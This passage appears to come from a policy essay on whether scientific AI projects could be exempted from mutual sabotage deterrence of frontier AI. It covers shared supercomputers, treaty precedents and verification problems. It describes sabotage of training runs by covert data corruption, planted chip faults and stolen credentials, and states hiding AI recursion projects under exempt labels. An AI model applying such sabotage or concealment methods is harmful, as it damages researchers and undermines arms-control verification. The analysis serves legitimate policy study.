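One of the programme's machines, Lux, is already running at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. According to OLCF, the laboratory's computing centre, Lux has more than 4,000 AMD chips. Half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year go to Genesis projects, and the other half go to AMD and to paying public or private partners. The centre adjusts how it divides the machine as demand changes.

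The smallest share a partner can buy is 175,000 node-hours over six months. Each node has eight chips, and each chip can perform 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. At 40% of top speed, the partner would get

175,000 × 3,600 × 8 × (5 × 10^15) × 0.4 ≈ 10^25 operations.

That is ten times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training, and more than twice the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1. Even the customer with the smallest contract could therefore have enough computing for a project that would worry a rival state, on a machine that also serves enzyme research.

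Argonne's computing centre, ALCF, is developing two much larger machines with NVIDIA and the cloud company Oracle. ALCF's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes Equinox, with 10,000 NVIDIA chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. Both were still at an early stage in mid-2026, according to ALCF's *Genesis Mission*. The centre's existing computers also run large language models that scientists use to analyse data and interpret simulations. The scientists want a language model close to their data, so some of the sharing is deliberate.

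### National machines and commercial clouds

Isambard-AI, in Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 NVIDIA chips. About 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 people used it in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. One team retrained a weather model to map air pollution, which took two days on eight chips. Another has used more than half a million chip-hours to build language models for Welsh, Cornish and other British languages. The UK AI Security Institute has used the machine to study how somebody could corrupt a language model through its training data.

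The largest project on such a machine may not be a language model. The company Prima Mente is using Isambard-AI to train Pleiades 2, a model for identifying types of Alzheimer's disease. The university says the model has 100 billion parameters and 80 trillion tokens of data. By the usual rule, training it would take 4.8 × 10^25 operations, 12 times DeepSeek-R1's total. But the company's allocation is a million chip-hours, which would supply less than a third of that even at the machine's advertised top speed. Perhaps the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, or the training does not use all the data. A foreign analyst who read only the published figures could easily mistake this dementia model for a frontier project.

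Commercial clouds mix customers in the same way. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 for several months on more than 2,000 NVIDIA H100 chips through an NVIDIA service on Amazon's cloud. Alam (2026), the chief technology officer of the Bristol centre, describes a British national system that combines public machines in Bristol and Cambridge with commercial clouds, so a scientist's work could run on any of them.

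Less public information is available about Chinese machines, but the pattern looks similar. Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen runs Cloud Brain II, a large computer built with Huawei's Ascend chips. Researchers used it in 2021 to train the language model PanGu-α, and the laboratory has also developed protein and drug-discovery models. If the United States promised to spare Chinese biology, it would therefore face much the same difficulty as China would if it made the same promise about American biology.

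### What an attack would hit

How much exempt work an attack would destroy depends on where it strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe forms of sabotage including covert interference with a training run and open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant. They do not work out how these attacks would affect other users, but the effects follow from how the machines are built.

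| Attack | The threatened run | Exempt work on the same machine | Other machines in the building | People nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupting one project's data or model | Spoiled | Usually unharmed | Unharmed | Unharmed |
| Disrupting the software that handles faulty chips | Slowed or stopped | Slowed or stopped | Usually unharmed | Unharmed |
| Disabling the cooling | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped if they share the cooling | Unharmed |
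| Cutting the building's power | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Usually unharmed |
| Disabling a nearby power plant | Stopped unless other supplies suffice | Stopped unless other supplies suffice | Stopped unless other supplies suffice | May lose power |

Secretly corrupting a model's training data may be both the most precise attack and the most effective. Developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model, so after a power cut they can resume from the last copy and lose perhaps a few hours of work, plus the time the machine is down. But if an attacker has been corrupting the data unnoticed for a month, the copies saved during that month are bad too. Hendrycks and colleagues add that training is unpredictable enough for such damage to pass as bad luck. A rival could therefore promise to spare exempt work on the same computers and still use this attack.

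A promise to spare exempt work would be harder to keep if the attacker could not get into the threatened project's files. The attacker might then go after software that the whole machine uses, or make the chips fail more often. Since the scheduler keeps moving jobs between nodes, a fault planted on some of the chips would eventually reach an exempt protein team using the same machine. Faults that made chips return slightly wrong numbers would be worse for science than a shutdown, because the team might publish the results.

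Sharing also gives the attacker more ways in. A company training one model can limit access to a few hundred employees, but Isambard-AI has thousands of users, and a spy could steal any of their passwords. Good security should stop a spy with one user's password from opening other users' files. Still, an operator that feared attack might exclude foreign scientists, whose work is one of the rival's reasons not to attack.

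Attacks on cooling or power hit everyone. If one stopped Isambard-AI for ten days, its users would lose

5,448 × 24 × 10 ≈ 1.3 million chip-hours,

which is more than twice what the British language models had used. The researchers could not easily make up the time, because demand for the machine has exceeded supply in every round of applications. UKRI, the British research funding agency, awards time on it for six or twelve months, so a project near the end of its term might never finish. A company with several data centres could move its threatened project to another one.

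The length of the interruption depends on the damage. A cyberattack that switched off the cooling pumps might stop work for a day, while replacing burnt-out equipment could take months. Backup generators may help after a power cut, but not if the cooling system has failed.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres far from cities. This would protect city residents, but not the work of scientists who use the data centres.

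### Exempt work as a shield

A government might want exempt work to share computers with its frontier project. If stopping the project also meant stopping dementia research and a weather service, a rival would hesitate, and the home countries of any foreign scientists might take offence.

Putting exempt and threatened work together strengthens deterrence in one way, because the state has more to lose if it is attacked. But a modest fall in the chance of punishment can outweigh a large increase in that potential loss. In the earlier example, the state held back because (*p* − *q*)*L*, at 50, was greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, at 40. Suppose that moving its science into the same building raises *L*, the loss from sabotage, from 100 to 120. If nothing else changes, (*p* − *q*)*L* rises to 60. But if the rival's reluctance to harm scientists also lowers *p*, the chance that it punishes a recursion,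 from 0.6 to 0.5, then (*p* − *q*)*L* is 48 and (1 − *p*)*G* is 50, so the state goes ahead.

Sharing a building with exempt work protects threatened work best against open attacks on that building. It offers much less protection against a hacker who can spoil one training run and leave the rest alone. If states promised never to harm exempt work, rather than just not to target it, every biology team would protect the projects that share its computers. That promise would make scientists safer only if the rival kept it, and the rival would have a strong motive to break it once a project it feared began using the same computers.

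### MIRI's rule for clusters of chips

Article V of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to move these clusters and submit a register of the chips' location, type and number, which they would then update at least every 90 days. The rule would cover three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building, Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix and every supercomputer.

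The figure of 16 chips comes from the treaty's limits on training compute. MIRI's drafters assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their top speed, so all 16 together perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, as noted earlier, somebody with an undeclared cluster could pass the lower of the treaty's two main limits in about a week (7.3 days) but would need about two years to pass the higher one.

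The article also says states should aim to avoid housing AI chips with other computers, except those that support the chips. The drafters cite the START I arms treaty of 1991, which kept long-range nuclear missiles away from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier. But they admit that separation is not strictly necessary and may not be desirable. Data centres often mix the two kinds of hardware already, and moving it could be more trouble than monitoring a mixed building.

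The bigger problem for an exemption is that this rule would separate AI chips from ordinary computers, but not protein models from language models, since both use AI chips. The article would even bring the two kinds of model closer together, because inspectors could require a state to move its chips into fewer buildings. A university with 24 H100s might have to send them to a large commercial data centre and use them remotely.

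The drafters want AI chips concentrated partly because that makes them easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. This is reasonable in a treaty that prohibits frontier training and puts inspectors on site, because any other work sharing a building with a biology team should then be harmless. MAIM has neither the prohibition nor the inspectors, so concentrating chips would put more science at risk in each attack.

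### Three ways to keep the work apart

Sites dedicated to exempt work would give the clearest protection, because a rival could leave the whole building alone. Horizon, which the University of Texas at Austin opened to its first users in November 2026, looks like a candidate. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) calls it the most powerful academic supercomputer in the United States. But an academic supercomputer might not qualify for exemption, since academics also study language models. If Isambard-AI became an exempt site, the teams working on Welsh and on AI safety might have to leave.

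Running exempt work on a separate machine may not protect it either, if that machine is on the same site as a threatened one. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, plans two supercomputers at Los Alamos: Mission for classified weapons work and Vision for open research (NNSA, 2026). If they shared a power supply, an attack on one could stop both.

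Dedicated sites would cost researchers more, mainly because more chips would sit idle. Suppose two groups each need 1,000 chips in most weeks and 4,000 for one week every three months. If their busy weeks do not coincide, they can share a machine with 5,000 chips, but separate machines would need 8,000 in total. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* gives a price of roughly £25,000 for each chip of the type in Isambard-AI, so the extra 3,000 would cost about £75 million. Scientists would also lose the language models that centres like Argonne's provide on the same machines, or have to reach them over a network. And the owner of a dedicated site could quickly switch its chips to frontier work.

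**Size caps** would cost less to set up, because a small cluster can go almost anywhere. A cap of 16 H100s would not affect the air-pollution project. But the British language models have already used more computing time than 16 chips could supply in three and a half years, and on MIRI's assumptions Evo 2 would have taken four and a half years on that many chips. Raising the cap to 1,000 chips would cut Evo 2's time to less than four weeks, but a cluster of that size could also perform 10^24 operations every 12 days. A cap high enough for the largest genome models would therefore allow projects that a rival fears, for the same reason that a limit on training compute does.

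**Declared time slots** would let exempt and threatened work keep sharing a machine. The operator would announce which nodes were doing exempt work and when, and the rival would promise not to target those jobs. Much of the paperwork already exists, since UKRI awards Isambard-AI time in blocks of 50,000 to 1.4 million chip-hours and OLCF sells Lux time by the node-hour. The rival would still need a way to verify the declarations.

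Time slots would make the machine less flexible. The operator could no longer give idle nodes to whoever was next in the queue, and a team whose job overran might have to wait weeks for another turn. A weather service could not use a machine available only in alternate weeks. ECMWF, for example, runs its AI forecasts four times a day.

Time slots would also give only narrow protection. A rival can time the corruption of a training run to a particular slot, but if it wrecks the cooling during a frontier slot, the machine will still be broken when the exempt slot begins. Time slots therefore help only if the rival also agrees not to attack the building. For a small weather service, a dedicated machine would probably be worth the cost. A team that needs thousands of chips for a few weeks would find one much harder to justify, and might prefer a shared machine even with a weaker promise of protection.

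## Would a rival believe the exemption and respect it?

Any exemption, such as a declared time slot for a biology team, protects the work only if the rival believes the declaration. Treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons offer some precedent, because they all had to allow civilian work that resembles weapons work.

### The right to peaceful nuclear energy

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), MIRI's Aaron Scher describes access to nuclear power as compensation for countries that give up the bomb.

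Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these countries' programmes stay civilian. *Trust, but P(verify)*, by the nuclear specialists Panda and James McKeon (2026), describes the agency's main task as detecting in good time whether a state has diverted a significant quantity of material it could use in weapons. The agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as significant. Inspectors can measure the plutonium and compare the result with the records, so an accused state and its accusers can argue about a specific figure.

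In May 1974, India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The term was respectable at the time because American and Soviet engineers had experimented with nuclear explosions for digging canals and releasing natural gas. India was outside the NPT, but it had promised Canada that it would use the reactor that made the plutonium only for peaceful purposes. Indian officials said the explosion kept this promise. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who led the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb, and the following year India openly tested nuclear weapons.

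India did not have to hide the explosion, because its promise concerned the purpose of the work, and the same device could serve a peaceful or a military purpose. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their controls, so later buyers faced stricter rules because of India's test. The NPT is better worded, because it forbids members without nuclear weapons to make any nuclear explosive device, whatever they call it. The exclusion suggested earlier would likewise apply to any system that can improve AI, whatever its stated purpose.

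The comparison between nuclear material and AI fails because AI is harder to monitor. Stealing plutonium leaves less of it in the store, but a dishonest government can copy a model and leave the original in place for inspectors. Converting a civilian nuclear programme to weapons also takes extra equipment and time, whereas a scheduler can give the same chips a different job within minutes.

Panda warns against confusing two kinds of inspection. The IAEA checks whether a country's nuclear programme is civilian, while arms-control treaties let rivals check each other's compliance with agreed limits. An exemption from MAIM would combine the harder parts of both, because a hostile government would have to judge whether another country's genome project was civilian.

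### A civilian front for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It permits vaccine production and medical research, but provides no inspectors to check what a laboratory is doing.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. It grew to employ tens of thousands of people, and its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. Some of its plants also made ordinary medical products, which made the cover more convincing.

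Western governments had clues that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. But Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat's weapons work only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

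The technology is part of the explanation, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). A missile silo is large and fixed in place, while a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents in a building full of trade secrets. Daley takes this comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose paper *Dual Use Deception* argues that the harder it is to tell a weapon from its civilian counterpart, the more monitoring states need. Political disputes over commercial secrecy, biodefence and export controls also helped to defeat later attempts to add inspections to the convention.

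A frontier training cluster is easier to find than one fermenter among many, because it needs so much power and cooling. But a project using the exemption as cover need not train a frontier model. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half the innovations behind two leading language models with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A small protein laboratory could therefore hide useful research on training methods, although testing whether a method works for large models takes more chips and is easier to detect.

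Informants may be more useful than satellites for finding work on this scale. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to detect covert AI projects, and suggests that offering their families asylum might encourage them. Still, Biopreparat operated for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected, and a cover project in AI might need only a few months.

An exemption without inspections would not be unusual. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms-control agreements have no oversight, and called this a political choice. But the Soviet Union used Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, to hide a biological weapons programme, so a rival would be unwise to accept such an exemption for work it had serious reason to fear.

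### Judging chemicals by their purpose

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. A water company may therefore keep tonnes of chlorine, but dropping chlorine on a town counts as using a chemical weapon. International investigators concluded that the Syrian air force did this in 2018, five years after Syria joined the convention.

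The rule did not prevent those attacks, but it has worked fairly well for the civilian chemical industry, largely because nobody has to rely on stated purposes alone. The convention also lists particular chemicals, requires companies that handle large amounts of them to declare it, and has inspectors visit their plants. Members declared 97 sites that had produced chemical weapons, and inspectors have verified that most of them were destroyed, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

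A member that suspects a hidden weapons plant can demand a short-notice inspection of any site, and the host may not refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. Presumably an accuser would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and might face a similar demand in return.

Chemical inspectors can check quantities, and a company that holds far more of a chemical than its products require looks suspicious. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power. A weather service that asked for enough chips to train a frontier model would look odd, but the Alzheimer's model on Isambard-AI shows that some honest projects plan to use computing power on that scale. Misuse is also harder to detect with AI than with chemicals. Chlorine attacks leave victims and chemical traces, whereas a laboratory that used its exempt status to improve language models might leave no evidence for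 outsiders to find until a better model appeared.

Rivals have sometimes used physical measurements to tell similar-looking weapons apart. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two had identical first stages, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. American inspectors could distinguish them with neutron detectors because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. No comparable measurement can yet reliably distinguish a protein model from a language model running on the same kind of chip.

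### Two covers among 200 projects

Without such a measurement, a rival would depend heavily on its intelligence agencies. Suppose they are as accurate as the imaginary test of registered projects described earlier, flagging 90% of covers and 5% of honest projects. If two of a state's 200 declared projects are covers, the agencies would flag an average of 1.8 covers and 9.9 honest projects, so again only about 15% of the flagged projects would be covers.

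More generally, let *c* be the share of declared projects that are covers, *d* the chance that the agencies flag a cover, and *f* the chance that they flag an honest project. Then

share of flagged projects that are covers = *cd* / (*cd* + (1 − *c*)*f*).

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Projects flagged | Share that are covers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 15% |
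| Agencies flag every cover | 11.9 | 17% |
| Agencies flag half of covers | 10.9 | 9% |
| Agencies flag 1% of honest projects | 3.8 | 48% |
| Agencies flag 10% of honest projects | 21.6 | 8% |
| One cover instead of two | 10.9 | 8% |
| Ten covers instead of two | 18.5 | 49% |

Even perfect detection of cover projects barely improves the result, because there are so few of them. Cutting false alarms helps much more, so a rival would gain more from information that clears honest projects than from better detection of dishonest ones. Releasing a model openly is one way to provide that information.

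The table also implies that if the exemption works and hardly anyone cheats, nearly every alarm will be false. Officials who remember Biopreparat may not allow for this.

By the earlier rule for weighing the two kinds of error, a rival would attack a project with a 15% chance of being a cover if it considered sparing a cover more than 5.5 times as bad as hitting an honest project (9.9 divided by 1.8). A government that feared for its survival might easily think so. Attacking all 12 projects would be a strong deterrent, since a cover would face a 90% chance of sabotage and an honest project only 5%. But the rival would hit about ten honest projects as well as the two covers, and their owner might well retaliate.

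A second check could make such an attack much harder to justify. Suppose inspectors visit the flagged projects and have the same error rates as the agencies, but make their mistakes independently. They would flag about 1.6 covers and 0.5 honest projects, so 77% of the projects that failed both checks would be covers. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, because a project that looks suspicious from outside may also look suspicious from inside. If inspectors wrongly failed half of the honest projects they visited, that share would drop to 25%.

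Governments have attacked civilian sites on thin evidence. In August 1998 the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, after its officials concluded that a soil sample contained an ingredient of nerve gas. Outside experts disputed the evidence. The factory had been an important source of medicine for the country.

### Would threats produce openness or secrecy?

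Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to provide better information. They argue that governments will not hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the vulnerability of their own AI projects gives them one. Rivals would begin by spying on each other, then add measures such as checking the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centres. Eventually they could make agreements that each side was able to enforce.

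Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, doubts that rivals could see enough of each other's AI work. Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms are harder to see and may matter as much. Senior American officials said that DeepSeek-R1 had surprised them. Arnold also describes the opposite mistake, in which American analysts see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service and conclude that it is racing ahead in AI. He is not optimistic that either government would distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones accurately and in time. Spying could also raise tensions, because the access that reveals a rival's progress may let the spy steal the technology.

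Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. These are reasonable grounds for preferring MAIM to an unmanaged race, but they do little to protect an exempt laboratory, because having several months to act does not help a rival decide whether a quiet biology project is hiding a recursion.

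Others question the threat itself. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that a state could rebuild a damaged data centre or move its training elsewhere. It could also deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate, and a 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If sabotage is unlikely for these reasons, an exemption is worth little, because the rival is promising not to do something it probably wouldn't have done anyway.

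Wildeford and Delaney also describe a strategy in which the United States would harden its data centres, promise massive retaliation and make its progress hard to judge. A government that chose this strategy would have good reason to refuse an exemption, because a register of its genuinely scientific projects would help the rival work out where its other AI projects were.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody can prove who was responsible. They expect governments to become more willing to disrupt AI projects as they grasp the danger. They also argue that a state that hardened its data centres would have less money for research and would confirm its rivals' suspicions.

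States seem unlikely to go to war over exempt scientific AI. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity, though either might take that risk if the other's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. This caution already gives a weather-forecasting centre, for example, some protection from missiles, so an exemption would add the most protection against covert sabotage.

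Covert sabotage would also be the hardest breach of the rival's promise for scientists to detect. Suppose 5% of the 200 declared projects, or ten, fail in an average year for ordinary technical reasons. Seven or 13 failures would not be surprising, so the total would not reveal whether the rival had secretly ruined two more. In an unlucky year without any sabotage, the owner might wrongly conclude that the rival had cheated. Hendrycks and Khoja consider it a strength of MAIM that it works without attribution, but being unable to attribute failures is a serious weakness for an exemption.

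Inspections and shared investigations of failures could help, but rivals might not agree on how much access to allow. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. Both numbers depended on how much uncertainty each government would accept, not on a technical calculation. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

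Daley expects a similar dispute over AI to be self-reinforcing. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis by AI could worsen the dispute, because even routine records of chip use might then reveal how fast a laboratory works or where its bottlenecks are.

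Foreign inspectors would learn few secrets by visiting open science projects such as ECMWF and the Arc Institute, which publish their models. Daley's argument applies more strongly to a drug company's private model, or to a science project that shares computers with a frontier laboratory. Daley recommends inspections that reveal only whether a state is complying, but admits that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile government.

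Daley also points out that inspection cannot give states an interest in restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja would presumably reply that the threat of sabotage does. That seems plausible when two states are evenly matched, but less so when one is slightly ahead and expects to make its lead permanent before its rival can act. A state in that position has the strongest reason to hide a project in an exempt laboratory.

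### Four forms of exemption

The amount a rival must take on trust depends on the form of the exemption. A blanket category would cover whole fields, such as weather and protein AI. A published list would name particular models or sites. Under self-declaration, any project below a size cap would be exempt once its owner declared it. Case-by-case approval would require somebody to examine each project before it began.

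| Form | Speed for scientists | Resistance to relabelling | Risk of mistaken attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket category | Immediate | Low | High if the rival suspects cheating |
| Published list | Slow to join, then immediate | Fairly high for a model, lower for a site | Low for listed work, higher for the rest |
| Self-declaration under a cap | A few days | Moderate | Moderate, since small projects cause less alarm |
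| Case-by-case approval | Weeks or months | High | Low once the rival has approved |

**A blanket category** works much like the Biological Weapons Convention, and Biopreparat shows how easily a state can exploit it by relabelling a project. The state could also make its cover projects harder to identify by declaring more projects overall. If it declared 400 projects instead of 200 and still had two covers, only 8% of the flagged projects would be covers. A blanket category is safest for weather forecasting, because other work is hardest to pass off under that label.

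The closest precedent for an exemption is probably the agreement India and Pakistan signed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, including during several military crises, although neither country inspects the other's sites. But an attack on a reactor could spread radioactive fallout across the region, which gives both countries a reason for restraint that would not apply to data centres. A data centre is also easier to repurpose than a reactor. It can switch from protein models to language models at the same site, so a list of exempt data centres would need more checking than India and Pakistan do.

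A list would also need frequent updates as scientists trained new models. Governments would have to disclose where the exempt work was, and a government that feared disclosure, as Saddam Hussein did, might leave sites off. Its rival could then mistake exempt work at an unlisted laboratory for a secret project outside the exemption.

**Self-declaration** is quick and would suit most scientific models, which need little computing. MIRI's draft treaty goes further, requiring no approval or oversight for training runs below 10^22 operations. The weakness is small-scale research on training methods, which Scher considers very hard to detect. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, objects more broadly that counting and capping suits weapons but not a general-purpose technology. That objection is stronger against a cap meant to control AI as a whole than against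 one used only to identify small projects that a rival can ignore.

### MIRI's carve-out and its vetoes

Article IV of MIRI's draft treaty sets out case-by-case approval in detail. The treaty's technical body could grant carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considered safe. A carve-out might permit a supervised training run above 10^24 operations, or create a presumption of approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24. The director-general could also include weather and materials models, though the clause does not mention them.

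The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions. Each country's on-site inspectors must also approve every monitored run, and it is unclear from the clause whether a presumption of approval would bind them. A large genome project could therefore be refused by either government or by either country's inspectors. If each of the four independently rejected 10% of honest projects, about a third of those projects would be blocked, since only about 66% (0.9^4) would get all four approvals.

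In exchange, rivals would find the surviving projects much more credible. Inspectors could examine the code and training data, and the technical body could ask for copies of the model during training. A Chinese official who had studied an American genome project would be less likely to mistake it for a cover, and Beijing would find it awkward to sabotage a training run that its own inspectors had approved.

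Either government could also use its veto to hold up a rival's cancer research, whether to protect its own drug industry or to win a concession over chip exports. That would tie unrelated demands to a single punishment, the mistake Pauly found in earlier coercion.

Another version of the clause appears on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would let two-thirds of the treaty's executive council approve a carve-out. A council of two would still need both votes, but on a council of nine, six members could overrule the United States or China. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would be approved automatically if the inspectorate did not respond within 30 days, although it could extend the deadline repeatedly.

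The website's version would also keep information about declared runs confidential unless the inspectorate found a violation, whereas the system of national inspectors described later would share it with the US and Chinese governments. Confidentiality would protect a drug company's secrets, but it would give a suspicious rival less reason to believe the company was only making drugs.

Scientists without an exemption could be worse off than if the scheme did not exist. MIRI's draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. This denies cheats an easy excuse, but the same presumption would apply to a university that trained an oversized genome model without permission.

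Rivals under MAIM could use the treaty's approval process without adopting the rest of the treaty. Each would let the other's experts examine its largest scientific projects. The workload might be manageable, since only two of the scientific models compared earlier exceeded 10^24 operations. The experts would need to return during training, because a model can change after they leave. Even then, a government that believed its rival was weeks away from superintelligence might disregard an approval from a month earlier, especially if the project's chips could have been switched to other work since.
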